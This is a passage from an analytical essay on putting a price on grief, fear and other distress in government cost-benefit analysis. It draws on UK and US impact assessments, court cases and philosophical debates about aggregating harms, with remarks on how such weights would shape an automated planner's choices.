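The same document does include a monetary figure for one effect of grief. Officials cite an estimate by the charity Sue Ryder that bereavement costs the British economy £22.9 billion a year in lost output, including £16.0 billion from people who are at work but can't work at full capacity. Because the estimate measures lost output, a retired widow's grief would add almost nothing to it.

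In the wider version, the switching value for the missing benefit is about £35 per person (£95.0 million a year divided by 2.7 million people). At £13,000 per WELLBY, that equals one point of life satisfaction for one day. The right to leave would cover its annual cost if it did at least that much good for the average eligible employee.

Eligibility is not take-up, however. The department assumed that only 10% of eligible employees would take the leave. If nobody else benefits, each of them must gain a good deal more:

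| Version of the policy | Who benefits | Number of people | Break-even benefit per person | Time for which life satisfaction must be one point higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wider | Everyone eligible | 2.7 million | £35 | 1 day |
| Wider | Only people who take leave | 268,000 | £354 | 10 days |
| Narrower | Only people who take leave | 170,000 | £238 | 7 days |

The figures for people who take leave are also more reliable, because the cost rises almost in step with their number. If take-up were 20%, the annual cost and the number of people sharing the benefit would both roughly double, so the break-even figure would stay near £354 per person taking leave. The figure per eligible person would rise to about £70.

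Two other adjustments matter less. The £13,000 is in 2019 prices and the business costs are mostly in 2024 prices, so updating the £13,000 would reduce the benefit the leave needs to produce. Spreading the one-off £73.8 million over ten years would have the opposite effect, raising the £35 to about £38.

Nobody seems to have measured whether ten days at one point higher is a realistic effect. A week at home after a parent's death could plausibly have that effect on someone who would otherwise have gone back to work the next morning. It would have no effect on someone whose employer would have granted the leave anyway, and 80% of the human resources professionals in one survey said their organisations already offered paid bereavement leave.

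Officials also suggest that the benefits are large enough because employees who choose unpaid leave must value it at a week's pay or more, and median weekly pay is £598, well above the £232 that their absence costs the business. But the employee gives up that pay, and although the employer saves it, the employer also loses a week's work. The choice to take leave therefore shows only that the leave is worth more to the employee than the lost pay, not how much more. To cover the cost to business, the employee's gain after lost pay would have to average about £236 for each week of leave.

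Willingness to give up pay also depends on what people can afford. The department cites a survey by the charity Marie Curie in which 49% of employees said they could not afford to stay off work and went back before they were ready. Someone who turns down unpaid leave because they need the money may be suffering as much as a colleague who takes it. Measuring the change in each person's life satisfaction would avoid this problem.

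### Assisted dying: care costs in figures, relatives in words

In the assisted dying assessments, officials could not say whether some of the effects were costs or benefits. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Terminally Ill Adults (End of Life) Bill* (22 April 2026) assesses a bill to let terminally ill adults in England and Wales get help to end their lives. The government was neutral on the bill, so the document compares a single option with the existing law.

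The department projected between 1,042 and 4,559 assisted deaths in the tenth year of the service, then estimated the cost of the care that these patients would no longer use. If an application takes two months and the patient would otherwise have lived for six, up to four months of care go unused. The department multiplied the number of deaths by the average cost of healthcare over that period. In its first published assessment, from May 2025, the upper estimate for the tenth year was almost £60 million. The department cautions that the health service might not spend less, because other patients need end-of-life care too.

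The department describes the effects on relatives and friends without quantifying them. It cites Australian research in which some relatives found meaning in supporting a loved one's wishes and had more time to prepare for the death. For others, the decision made grief harder or divided the family. Unpaid carers might spend less time providing care but more on paperwork and appointments. About 120,000 carers in England are aged 5 to 17, and the department notes that the effects on them may differ from those on adults.

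A number for these effects would need to show whether they are positive or negative, as well as how large they are. The crime estimates needed only the severity and duration of fear, because fear is assumed to be harmful to victims. Here an average near zero could mean that few relatives are affected, or that many feel great relief and just as many feel great distress. A planner that stored only the average could not distinguish between these cases.

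The usual measure of health, the QALY, fails for a similar reason. It counts a longer life as a gain, so an assisted death always registers as a loss. If a year in full health is valued at £70,000, four months at half quality are worth about £11,700, and a formula would record that loss even for a patient who had asked for an assisted death. The department therefore decided against using QALYs. It also gave no overall total, and warned that adding up only the quantified elements "would not give a comprehensive assessment" of the bill's effect.

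The warning matters because only some of the elements have figures. A planner that ignored it would subtract the cost of staff and training from the saving on care, and so would rate the bill more highly the more care the patients would otherwise have needed. The patients' own wishes and their families' grief would not affect the score.

Critics on both sides objected to how the assessment weighed money against people. David Albert Jones, an opponent, wrote in *Ending life as cutting costs* that the savings arise only because patients are dead, and called the assessment "truly a sinister document". Supporters thought it left out the suffering that the present law causes. My Death, My Decision, which campaigns for assisted dying, quoted the department's warning and argued that the figures leave out "the human costs of doing nothing". Kim Leadbeater, the MP behind the bill, also said the issue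 was the human cost, not pounds and pence, according to City AM's *MP defends 'human cost' of assisted dying bill after impact assessment*.

Both complaints are fair, but neither shows that the officials should have left out the care costs, which ministers have to plan for whatever they think of the principle. When asked for the cost to the health service, the health minister Baroness Merron declined to give a total or net figure (Merron, 2025, *Terminally Ill Adults (End of Life) Bill*). That follows the Green Book's reasoning, since a net figure would have looked like a verdict.

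On 28 August 2026, the Department of Health and Social Care published another assessment, *Terminally Ill Adults (End of Life) Bill 2026* (2026), for a new bill from the MP Lauren Edwards. Its modelling raised the expected number of assisted deaths by 60%, according to The Catholic Herald's *Government raises estimate of assisted suicide deaths by 60 per cent*. Opponents soon used the assessment in their campaign. Pollock (2026), in *Revised assisted dying estimates show bill is not fit for purpose*, thought it showed a bleak future under the bill. Another critic, in Politics Home's *The impact assessment sets out why I cannot support the assisted dying bill* (2026), gave it as the reason for opposing the bill.

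The higher projection shows a practical weakness of describing effects in words. If nothing else in the calculation changes, 60% more deaths mean 60% more unused care, and a spreadsheet updates that figure automatically. The number of bereaved families would also rise by 60%, but a paragraph about their grief would stay the same. Officials could state how many bereaved relatives each projection implies, even without putting a monetary value on grief.

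### The United States: from Three Mile Island to the prison-rape rule

American courts have had to decide whether agencies must consider distress. *Metropolitan Edison Co. v. People Against Nuclear Energy* (1983) arose after one of the two reactors at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, partly melted down in 1979. The other reactor was shut for refuelling at the time, and its owner wanted to restart it. A group of local residents argued that a restart would seriously damage their psychological health. They wanted the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to consider this harm under the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major decisions.

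An appeals court agreed with the residents, but the Supreme Court unanimously reversed its ruling. Although the justices were willing to assume that health includes psychological health, the Act covers only effects that follow closely from a change in the physical environment. Here, the restart would create a risk of an accident, residents would perceive that risk, and the perception would distress them. The Court held that a risk is not itself a change in the physical environment, so the Act did not require the commission to study the distress.

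The Court also argued on practical grounds that agencies would struggle to tell psychological harm from plain opposition to nuclear power, and that studying every such claim could use up the resources they need to protect the environment. These are real problems, though surveys of distress have improved a lot since 1983. For example, the K6 questionnaire that Suzuki and colleagues used around Fukushima has no questions about people's views on nuclear energy.

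The ruling separates harms by their cause, regardless of severity. Annoyance from aircraft noise in Phoenix could pass the test, because noise is a physical change, but a much more severe fear of a crash could not. The Court did not need to answer the ethical question of whether a fear should count less if the danger is remote. It decided only what this one Act obliges agencies to do, and did not forbid them from studying fear.

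Nearly three decades later, the US Department of Justice went much further than the law had required the nuclear commission to go. In 2012 it issued national standards under the Prison Rape Elimination Act of 2003 for preventing sexual abuse in prisons, jails and juvenile facilities. Its analysts estimated that more than 209,400 people had suffered such abuse in 2008. They grouped the cases by severity and assigned a dollar value to each kind.

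They used two methods. The first, based on a survey of how much the public would pay to reduce rape in their communities, valued the most serious abuse of an adult at about $310,000. The second, based on victims' compensation, including jury awards for pain and suffering, gave about $480,000. Neither method fits prison rape perfectly, because people who answered the survey were probably thinking partly of their own safety, which a rape in a prison doesn't threaten, and juries see only the cases that reach court.

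The analysts put the total harm at about $51.9 billion a year and the cost of full compliance at about $469 million. The standards would therefore cover their cost if they prevented slightly under 1% of the harm. Preventing about 1,500 of the most serious cases a year, valued at $310,000 each, would be enough. The department did not have to predict how well the standards would work, because almost any success would justify the expense. Even if the true value of the harm were a tenth of its estimate, preventing 9% of the harm would have been enough.

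In the United States, Circular A-4, from the White House budget office, tells agencies how to analyse regulations. The Biden administration rewrote it in 2023, but in January 2025 President Trump ordered the office to restore the 2003 version, which was still in force at the start of 2026. That version asks agencies to monetise effects where they can, and to describe the other effects and their importance. It also recommends threshold analysis, the American name for calculating a switching value.

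The same executive order limits how much putting a price on distress can influence regulation. It requires agencies to identify ten existing regulations to repeal for each new one, and caps the total cost of new regulations. Benefits don't offset costs under the cap, so a rule expected to prevent $10 billion of grief at a cost of $1 billion would still use up $1 billion of the agency's allowance.

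In January 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone, starting with a rule on gas turbines. It considered the existing estimates too uncertain, but still put a dollar value on the costs to industry. If agencies can drop the dollar value of preventing an asthma attack or an early death because the estimates are uncertain, they could far more easily drop the value of preventing fear, for which the evidence is usually weaker.

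### New Zealand's shared list of values

Government departments can differ in whether they put a monetary value on distress. New Zealand's Treasury tries to reduce this inconsistency with CBAx, a cost-benefit spreadsheet it has offered to government agencies since 2015. It includes a database of monetary values for effects on areas such as health, crime and social contact. Researchers derived some of these values from life satisfaction surveys. Agencies can use a listed value or justify their own, and they describe in words the effects they can't value in money.

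A shared list makes proposals easier to compare. If the health ministry values a year of anxiety at twice the figure the justice ministry uses, its projects can look better even when they help people less. A shared list is also more likely to include values for side effects outside an agency's usual work. For example, transport officials may know little about loneliness, but they can look up its value on the list.

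An AI planner could use such a database as its set of weights with little change, but an error in one value would then affect every plan that relies on it. If the value for loneliness is half what it should be, all of those plans will undercount loneliness by half, and comparing them won't reveal the error.

### Whether to put a price on distress

Supporters of pricing such harms argue that every decision already implies a price. A minister who refuses to spend £1 million to spare 10,000 people some distress has judged that sparing each of them is worth less than £100. An explicit price would make that judgement visible and help keep it consistent across decisions.

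The arithmetic is sound, but it gives the minister little guidance on how to decide. In *Pricing the Priceless* (2002), the best-known case against monetising, the economist Frank Ackerman and the law professor Lisa Heinzerling deny that governments need a price to make good decisions. For example, a law can require factories to use the best available pollution controls without anyone pricing the illness this prevents. A price worked out afterwards from such a law describes the decision but did not guide it. It is harder to deny that an AI planner needs a price, because any planner that trades distress against money using a weighted sum must contain an exchange rate between them.

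Supporters also say that an unpriced harm is, in practice, priced at zero. Ackerman and Heinzerling agree that this happens, but see it as a reason to rely less on totals. The costs of regulations usually have market prices and the benefits usually don't, so a method that relies on totals tends to favour doing nothing. Richard Revesz, a law professor who later ran the White House office that reviews regulations, argues in *Quantifying Regulatory Benefits* (2014) that agencies should instead keep extending the list of benefits they value, since they have already learned to value many that once seemed impossible to quantify.

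The British evidence suggests that people don't always treat an unpriced effect as worth nothing. Every priced effect of bereavement leave was negative or negligible, yet Parliament created a right to it in the Employment Rights Act 2025. The leave was a manifesto commitment, so ministers had decided on it before officials estimated its effects. An unpriced harm without such political support may well count for less.

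A rough price has not been shown to be better than none, but it probably is when analysts know the direction of the effect and roughly how many people it touches. The prison-rape estimates were crude, but they would still have supported the standards if they had been wrong by a factor of ten. A rough price is much less likely to help for relatives in the assisted dying assessment, where it is disputed whether the effect on them is good or bad overall. A price that is too low can also do as much damage as no price. In the earlier clinic example, giving distress half its true weight led to the same closures as giving it none. A low price may also be harder to notice than a missing one, because there is no empty cell in the table to prompt a question.

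Ackerman and Heinzerling first argue that prices for things nobody sells are unreliable. People have little practice at saying what they would pay to avoid grief, and their answers depend on their income. Wellbeing valuation answers part of this objection, but it still requires converting life satisfaction into pounds, and the earlier estimates of that conversion differed by a factor of six. Analysts could avoid the conversion by comparing plans in WELLBYs alone, at least when the plans cost the same.

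They also object that discounting makes future harms look trivial. That is a serious problem for illnesses that appear decades after exposure to a chemical, but much less of one for grief, most of which comes in the years just after a death. In any case, the objection is to a particular discount rate, and analysts can put a price on distress while using a lower rate or none at all.

Their moral objection is stronger. A total does not show who suffers or whether anyone had a right not to suffer. In *Cost-Benefit Jumps the Shark* (2011), Heinzerling criticised the draft analysis of the prison-rape standards on these grounds. She argued that if prisoners have a right not to be raped, the government should protect it whether or not the public would pay enough to make protection worthwhile. A higher price would not resolve her objection, because she objects to making the right depend on a price.

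A government can accept that and still use prices. It can forbid certain outcomes, however much money they would save, and use prices to choose among the remaining options. Congress had partly done this with prison rape. It had required national standards but also told the department not to impose substantial extra costs on prisons, so someone had to judge how much protection was worth its cost. Most diffuse emotional harms, such as annoyance at a new bus timetable, are easier cases because few people think they have a right to be spared them.

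Finally, Ackerman and Heinzerling doubt that monetising makes decisions more open. The assumptions are in technical appendices that few citizens can follow, and a single total can make a political choice look like a calculation. The Home Office's tables support both sides of this argument. Anyone who reads them can see that the analysts assume anxiety lasts three years after an assault and two months after a burglary, and can dispute either figure. But a burglary victim who is still afraid to sleep at home after a year would have to find the table before they could dispute the two-month figure.

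## Which distress should count, and how small harms add up

Once distress has a monetary value, a planner can trade it against anything else that has one, including a human life. Haslam and colleagues value the physical and emotional harm of a homicide at £2,247,260, which is about 173 WELLBYs at £13,000 each. At the same rate, a 0.01-point drop in one person's life satisfaction for a month counts as a loss of £10.83. On these official figures, about 207,000 such losses equal the harm to one murder victim, so a planner that had to choose would accept a murder to spare 210,000 people that small loss.

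Each person in the crowd loses the equivalent of one point of life satisfaction for about seven hours, perhaps the effect of a bad day at work. By the same arithmetic, all 673 homicides in England and Wales in 2019 to 2020 did as much harm as a fall of 0.0025 points in the average adult's life satisfaction for a year.

The size of the crowd depends on the price of a WELLBY. At the Treasury's lower estimate of £10,023, the crowd would need 269,000 people. At the £80,000 implied by some research on income, 34,000 would be enough. But anyone who finds the comparison absurd at 207,000 will probably find it absurd at 269,000 too, because they object to the idea that any number of people would be enough.

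### The transmitter room

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon gave the best-known example of this objection in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Equipment at a television station has fallen on a technician called Jones, crushing his hand and giving him extremely painful electric shocks. Rescuers can free him only by turning off the transmitter for 15 minutes, which would interrupt a World Cup match that many people are watching. The match has an hour left, and Jones's injury won't get worse if he waits. Scanlon thought the rescuers should free him at once, however many people are watching.

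His reasoning came from contractualism, the theory that an act is wrong if somebody could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. Only individuals can object to a principle, and only because of how it affects them. Each objection is weighed against the opposing objections one at a time. An hour of agony is far worse than missing a quarter of an hour of football, so Jones's objection is stronger than any single viewer's. The viewers' combined disappointment makes no difference, because no single person suffers it.

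Comparing objections one at a time has a weakness. If the tide is rising around five strangers on one rock and one on another, it gives no reason to save the five, because each of them has the same objection to drowning as the one. In *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, Scanlon (2025) calls his earlier attempt to bar all adding up across people a mistake. On his revised view, anyone who objects to a principle has to consider everybody who would lose if the objection succeeded, and those considerations add up as ordinary reasons do. For example, a father deciding whether to work late has more reason to go home if both his wife and his daughter want him there than if only one of them does.

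Numbers now matter, but only when the reasons are relevant to the decision, and Scanlon thinks relevance depends on more than size. The television company may have promised the viewers who paid for the match that it would not be interrupted. Jones's pain is reason enough to break that promise, so the viewers have no claims to add up. But when the company schedules routine maintenance, their annoyance counts, and it should choose a time when few people are watching. Scanlon admits that he has no general account of relevance, or of when many small burdens outweigh a few large ones. A planner that followed his view would need to know what each decision is about and what the people involved owe one another, and a table of WELLBYs doesn't include this information.

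A reader commenting on Crooked Timber's *Philosophers and the World Cup* (2006) objected that Jones needs rescuing from harm, while the viewers only miss a benefit. The example might then show that harms matter more than benefits, and leave open whether small harms add up. The homicide comparison avoids this problem because everyone in it suffers a harm.

### Norcross's case for adding up

Alastair Norcross, a utilitarian philosopher, accepts the conclusion that Scanlon finds absurd. In *Comparing Harms: Headaches and Human Lives* (1997), he argued that preventing enough mild headaches would justify letting a person die. He reasoned that enough cases of severe paralysis are worse than one death, enough cases of something slightly milder are worse than one case of severe paralysis, and so on down to headaches. If "worse than" is transitive, so that A is worse than C whenever A is worse than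 B and B is worse than C, enough headaches are worse than a death.

A critic has to reject either a rung of the ladder or transitivity. Rejecting a rung means accepting that one harm is worse than any number of harms only slightly milder, which is hard to believe of any particular pair. Rejecting transitivity is a serious step too, although Tomlin (2017), in *On limited aggregation*, notes that a critic can less drastically keep "worse than" transitive and deny only that "ought to be chosen over" is. Even then, a planner that searches by comparing plans two at a time could go from A to B to C and back to A without ever settling.

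Norcross also appealed to speed limits. A lower limit would save lives, yet most people accept some extra deaths so that millions of journeys can be a little shorter. The obvious reply is that drivers share both the risk and the convenience, whereas Jones suffers all the pain so that other people can watch the football.

Fried (2015), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, explains why it matters whether people judge a rule before or after they know who the victim will be. Beforehand, they mostly favour the rule that is best for them on average, which is close to the rule with the highest total benefit. Someone who already knows they will die because of a new bridge will object to it, however much traffic it relieves. If that objection always won, it would rule out nearly every useful activity that carries some risk. Fried concludes that rules for ordinary risky conduct must let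 small benefits to many people outweigh a serious harm to one.

This makes the homicide comparison look much less strange. If each of the 207,000 people is equally likely to be the victim, each has to decide whether to accept a 1 in 207,000 chance of death to avoid a loss worth £10.83. Some would accept it and some wouldn't, but accepting it is no longer absurd. The argument fails if the risk and the distress fall on different people. A planner might spare a whole city some annoyance by cutting patrols on two estates where young men are far more likely to be killed, and those young men would have good reason to reject the trade-off. Fried treats uneven risks as exceptions for bodily harm, but they may well be normal for police patrols.

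Critics also object that adding up harms ignores the separateness of persons, since nobody experiences the total. Norcross (2009), in *Two dogmas of deontology*, replies that critics rarely explain this charge and that it poses no special threat to theories like his. Five deaths are worse than one, even though nobody experiences the sum of them.

### Effects too small to notice

Some people reject the homicide comparison because a loss of 0.01 points is too small to feel. Derek Parfit argued against this reasoning in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagined a thousand torturers, each with one victim. Each torturer turns a switch a thousand times, and no single turn makes a noticeable difference, but by the end the victim is in agony. The torturers then change their method so that each presses a button that turns every victim's switch once. The victims suffer exactly as before, yet no torturer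 has made anyone's pain noticeably worse.

If imperceptible effects didn't matter, none of these torturers would be doing wrong, which Parfit thought plainly false. He argued that even if a difference nobody can feel is not a difference in pain, each torturer would still be acting wrongly, because together they inflict great suffering and each of them knows it.

The example supports adding up small effects on the same person. A planner that assessed each new flight separately might find that none of them noticeably bothered anyone, approve them all and leave a neighbourhood with constant noise. It should add up each person's losses from all plans before deciding whether the total is too small to count. But Parfit's victims end up in agony, while nobody in the crowd of 207,000 ever loses more than 0.01 points for a month. His argument removes one reason for ignoring the crowd's losses, but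 it doesn't show that they can outweigh a death.

### Counting only the claims that are large enough

Many people want the number of people affected to count in some cases but not in others. *How should we aggregate competing claims?* (Voorhoeve, 2014) defends a rule for this, called Aggregate Relevant Claims. Under this rule, everyone whose wellbeing is at stake has a claim, which is stronger the more they would gain from help and the worse off they would be without it. A claim counts only if it is strong enough relative to the strongest competing claim. The right choice is the one that satisfies the greatest total of claims that count.

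*Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize* (Voorhoeve, 2015) proposes a test for whether a claim is strong enough to count against a stronger one: the person with the weaker claim, caring about themselves as much as morality permits, must be able to decently put it ahead of a stranger's stronger claim. Someone could use their own resources to prevent their own paraplegia, even if those resources might have saved a stranger's life, but could not do so to relieve a headache. Enough cases of paraplegia can therefore outweigh a death, but no number of headaches can.

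In an online survey of 532 people, mostly philosophy students and philosophers, 63.9% gave this pair of answers. Voorhoeve (2018), in *Healthy Nails versus Long Lives*, reviews other surveys and infers a figure of 19.5% from a study of the general public. That study compared quadriplegia with paralysis in one foot. Paralysis in one foot is much worse than a headache, so the figure probably understates support for the rule. He calls the evidence low-quality.

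A Dutch advisory council made a similar proposal in 2006, recommending against publicly funding treatment for ailments, such as fungal nail infections, that cause less than 0.1 disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) per person per year. One DALY is one lost year of healthy life. A coalition government adopted the outline of the plan in 2012. Voorhoeve supports its general form but not the annual threshold. An illness that causes 0.09 DALYs a year for 60 years would fall below it, although the person would lose the equivalent of 5.4 healthy years. He tentatively judges that nobody has to give up more than a few months of healthy life to save a young stranger, which would put the threshold at a lifetime loss of 0.33 DALYs or less.

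At the Treasury's rate of seven WELLBYs per healthy year, 0.33 DALYs is about 2.3 WELLBYs. The loss to each person in the crowd is almost 3,000 times too small to count against a murder. Aircraft noise, at −0.147 points, would count after about 16 years of exposure. But the widow in the earlier example lost only 1.7 WELLBYs, so her grief would not count against a death. A threshold meant to exclude headaches could therefore exclude a good deal of ordinary grief, unless a planner's designers set it well below the top of Voorhoeve's range.

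### The lifeboat and other objections

One objection is that the rule merely restates the judgements it is supposed to explain. Voorhoeve answers that a principle gains support from fitting judgements people hold confidently, and that the sympathy test gives the rule a separate basis. This seems a fair reply, although people who don't share those judgements have less reason to accept the rule.

A harder objection is that adding an option nobody will choose can change the decision. Suppose officials can save either a thousand people from paraplegia or a billion people from losing a finger. The billion have the greater total claim, so the rule tells officials to save the fingers. They then discover that they could instead save one person from death. If a lost finger is too minor to count against a death, the rule now tells them to prevent the paraplegia, even though they still won't save the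 life.

Voorhoeve compares this with a promise. You may keep your spare room empty rather than take in an asylum seeker. Once you have promised the room to a friend, you may not keep it empty, but you may still give it to the asylum seeker. The promise changes what you may do even if you don't fulfil it. In the same way, he argues, saving fingers would be disrespectful to the dying person, while preventing paraplegia would not.

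Tomlin shows that this reply doesn't work when one group contains both large and small claims. Suppose a lifeboat crew can reach either 100 people facing a mild impairment or ten facing a severe one. Suppose also that ten mild cases outweigh one severe case, ten severe cases outweigh one death, and a mild case is too small to count against a death. The crew therefore sets off towards the 100, but then learns that a dying person is with them. The mild claims no longer count, because the strongest claim is now a death, and the ten severe cases outweigh that death. The crew has to turn back, so the dying person's presence has made the larger group less likely to be saved.

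The rule could instead compare each claim only with the strongest claim in the opposing group. Identical claims would then count on one side but not the other. In another of Tomlin's cases, adding one mild claim to a dying person's group and a billion mild claims to the opposing group can switch the decision in favour of the dying person's group. He considers further repairs and suspects that none will avoid both kinds of problem.

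This is probably the most serious objection for a planner, because real plans nearly always mix large and small effects. A planner might reject a hospital plan only because someone had added a life saved to its benefits. Developers could at least test for this fault by adding a benefit to a plan and checking that its rank doesn't fall.

Splitting a decision into parts can also change the answer. According to *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*, a reply to Joe Horton, he argues that some versions of limited aggregation let two groups that lose separately win when they are combined and compared with the two groups that beat them. A planner using such a version might choose differently depending on whether it considered two districts together or one after the other. *Aggregation and Reductio* (Wu 2021) traces a related argument of Horton's to assumptions about how choices at different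 times should fit together, and gives reasons to reject them.

Finally, the rule may conflict with what health services do. The philosopher John Broome points out that British hospitals give patients painkillers for headaches, although the money would eventually cure a few people with severe illnesses. Voorhoeve replies that comfortable patients may recover better, that minor ailments sometimes become serious, and that taxpayers may pay more willingly for a service that treats small problems. He also cites Oregon's health programme for poor residents, where officials caused outrage in 1990 by ranking tooth capping above treatment for fatal appendicitis.

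### What each view asks a planner to compute

The views differ most when small losses compete with a death. Suppose a planner has enough money to do one of three things: prevent one homicide, worth 173 WELLBYs; spare 300,000 people a loss of 0.01 points for a month, worth 250 WELLBYs in total; or spare 100 people a loss of three WELLBYs each, worth 300 in total.

| View | What the planner computes | One life or 300,000 tiny losses | One life or 100 substantial losses |
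|---|---|---|---|
| Adding up (Norcross) | The total of all losses | Prevents the tiny losses | Prevents the substantial losses |
| Adding up with extra weight for the worst off | The weighted total | Depends on the weight | Depends on the weight |
| One-to-one comparison (Scanlon in 1998) | The largest loss to any one person | Saves the life | Saves the life |
| Limited aggregation (Voorhoeve) | The total, leaving out losses too small beside the largest competing one | Saves the life | Prevents the substantial losses |

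Giving extra weight to the worst off only raises the number of tiny losses needed to outweigh the death. Scanlon's revised view isn't in the table because his idea of relevance depends on the kind of decision.

The disagreement matters less for most plans, because they trade distress against money and convenience. If a plan saves each taxpayer £5 and causes each resident annoyance valued at £10, no large claim competes with the residents' small ones, so even limited aggregation counts the annoyance in full. Limited aggregation therefore does not support a fixed minimum like the one that removed aircraft noise from the analysis in Phoenix, where the alternative was a modest fuel bill. But if the savings would pay for treatment that keeps people alive, limited aggregation could exclude nearly all the small harms, because they would be competing with deaths. A planner that used it would need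 data on where the savings go.

### Distress at a neighbour's race or religion

All these calculations count a loss regardless of its cause. Fried notes that philosophers on both sides commonly "launder" people's preferences, removing morally offensive ones before comparing anything. Life satisfaction figures go through no such process. If 500 residents each become 0.1 points less satisfied for a year because a Muslim family has moved in, the loss is 50 WELLBYs, or £650,000. If the four members of the family each gain 0.5 points from their new home, their gain is worth £26,000. A planner that allocates public housing by these totals would house the family elsewhere.

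In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin gave a reason to leave such distress out. He distinguished personal preferences, about what people have or do themselves, from external preferences, about what others should have. He argued that adding up preferences seems fair because everyone counts equally, and that counting external preferences undermines this equality by making a person's prospects depend partly on how much others like or respect them. Dworkin thought this was a form of double counting. If people who never swim vote for a pool because they admire swimmers, each swimmer benefits from someone else's preference as well as their own.

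The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied that nobody's preference counts twice here. The admirer has one preference and the swimmer has another, and leaving out the admirer's would mean counting the admirer less than other people. Hart seems right that there is no double counting. But Dworkin's worry about equality still applies, because the family's housing would depend on what its neighbours think of it.

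A bigger difficulty is that excluding every external preference removes good ones too. A mother's wish for her son to live is partly a preference about what happens to someone else. A planner that ignored all such feelings would ignore much of grief along with bigotry. Dworkin also recognised that personal and external preferences can be hard to separate. A white student who wants white classmates has a preference about his own surroundings, but it depends on contempt for other people.

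The economist John Harsanyi proposed a narrower exclusion in *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977). He argued that utilitarian ethics rests on goodwill towards everyone, and that goodwill towards one person can't require helping them hurt another out of malice. He therefore excluded antisocial preferences, such as sadism, envy, resentment and malice, but still counted everything else about the people who hold them. His rule would count grief but exclude hatred of a neighbour's religion.

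It's less clear what to do about a sincere fear based on prejudice, such as a belief that the family will bring crime. Surveys rarely record why someone is unhappy, so the planner would need information about the causes of distress as well as the scores. The simplest safeguard is to forbid the planner from using race or religion to decide where people live, even if doing so would lower total distress.

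Prejudice can also distress people who don't share it. In *Palmore v. Sidoti* (1984), a Florida court had taken a young girl from her white mother, who had married a Black man, partly because the girl might suffer from other people's hostility. Her suffering would have been real, and she had done nothing wrong. The US Supreme Court unanimously reversed the decision, holding that the law may not give effect to private biases. Distress like hers can still be a reason to help, for example by dealing with bullying at school, even when it shouldn't determine what other people may do.

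### Fear of a risk that is not there

In *Fear Assessment* (2004), the legal scholar Matthew Adler argued that regulators should count fear as they count coughs and headaches. They would predict how many days of fear a rule prevents and multiply that number by a standard price per day, based on surveys of what people would pay. He reasoned that cost-benefit analysis is supposed to include whatever makes people's lives go worse, and fear does. In his view, fear based on a mistaken belief should count too, because a mistaken belief can cause as much fear as a true one.

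Someone can accept that fear is bad and still think it matters whether the fear is mistaken, because a mistaken fear can have a cheaper remedy. Accurate information may relieve an unfounded fear, though not a cough. Cass Sunstein, another legal scholar, makes this point in *Laws of Fear* (2005) and related work. He accepts that fear is a real harm, but thinks governments should try to inform people before spending money on a danger that hardly exists. He also warns that when a danger is vivid, people neglect how unlikely it is.

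Suppose 10,000 people each lose 0.1 points for a year because they fear a harmless phone mast. Their loss is 1,000 WELLBYs, or £13 million. Suppose also that moving the mast would cost £2 million and end the fear. A programme of home visits and public measurements would cost £100,000 and reduce the fear by 30%, a benefit of £3.9 million. The visits are much better value, but £9.1 million of fear would remain, so on Adler's reasoning it would still be worth moving the mast afterwards.

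Sunstein's position is compatible with this, since he accepts that fear may justify action when information fails to reduce it. But moving the mast could convince people elsewhere that masts are dangerous. If the move led 200,000 people who live near other masts to lose 0.01 points each for a year, the new fear would cost £26 million, twice as much as the original fear. A planner that assessed each mast separately would leave out this cost.

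Residents who oppose the mast want officials to protect them from radiation, so they may feel disrespected if they learn that officials moved it only to calm them down. Harsanyi distinguished people's actual preferences from their true preferences, which are what they would want if they had the relevant facts and reasoned carefully. By that test, the residents have no true preference for moving the mast. Their fear still gives officials a strong reason to visit, measure the radiation and listen to them, but a weaker reason to move the mast.

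After Charleston's water contamination, by contrast, residents worried because they didn't know how dangerous the chemical was and had little reason to trust quick reassurance. A planner should judge whether a fear was founded by what people could reasonably have believed at the time, even if the danger later turned out to be small.

### Grief that depends on being told

Grief usually starts when someone learns of a loss. If a man dies abroad and his sister never hears of it, her life satisfaction doesn't fall. A planner that scores only what people feel would therefore treat the phone call telling her as the cause of the harm. If she would lose 1.7 WELLBYs, not telling her would appear to save £22,100.

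Suppose a woman's brother has died, but she has not yet received the call telling her. Whether she has already lost anything depends on what wellbeing is. If it consists only of experiences, she has lost nothing yet. If it also depends on whether the things she cares about go well, his death is already a loss to her. People who would want to know that a partner was deceiving them seem to hold something like the second view, because they care about more than how their lives feel.

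A planner can avoid favouring silence without settling this. It can count the sister's expected grief from the moment of death, whether or not anyone tells her, so that concealing the death doesn't improve the score. The way officials break the news can still change the score, so a careful visit would rank above an abrupt text message if it caused less distress.

This rule records some grief that nobody ever feels, which someone who thinks only felt distress counts would call a mistake. It also needs an exception for people who have asked not to know something, such as a patient who doesn't want to hear how long they have left. The planner has no reason to treat silence as concealment when it respects what the person wants.

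### People nobody mourns

Counting mourners' grief as part of the harm of a death seems to give less weight to the lives of people with fewer mourners. A planner that does this will favour saving people with large families. Most people would reject that conclusion, since a lonely person has as much to lose by dying as anyone else.

If grief were the only cost in the formula, the death of someone with no friends or family would cost nothing. The usual reply is to give every life the same value and add grief on top. If that value is the Home Office's £2,247,260, and the death of a person with five close relatives causes grief valued at £110,500, then the death of someone nobody mourns still costs about 5% less than that person's death.

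That prevents the worst result, but a planner that ranks plans by totals will act on even a small difference. Saving 96 people with five relatives each would score £226.3 million, while saving 100 people with none would score £224.7 million, so the planner would let four more people die because the 100 had nobody to grieve for them. Dworkin's argument about external preferences applies here too. A person's chance of rescue should not depend on how many people love them, any more than it should depend on how many dislike them.

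One defence of the planner is that the 96 deaths would leave 480 people bereaved. Their suffering is real, but each of them loses far less than a person who dies. Under limited aggregation, their grief would not count if it fell below the threshold, as the widow's did at the top of Voorhoeve's range. Tomlin mentions a related case from the philosopher Frances Kamm, in which a rescuer can either save one person's life, or save another's and also cure a third person's sore throat. Kamm holds that the sore throat is too trivial to decide who lives. Grief is much worse than a sore throat, so her reasoning is less secure when applied to a parent whose life falls apart after a child's death.

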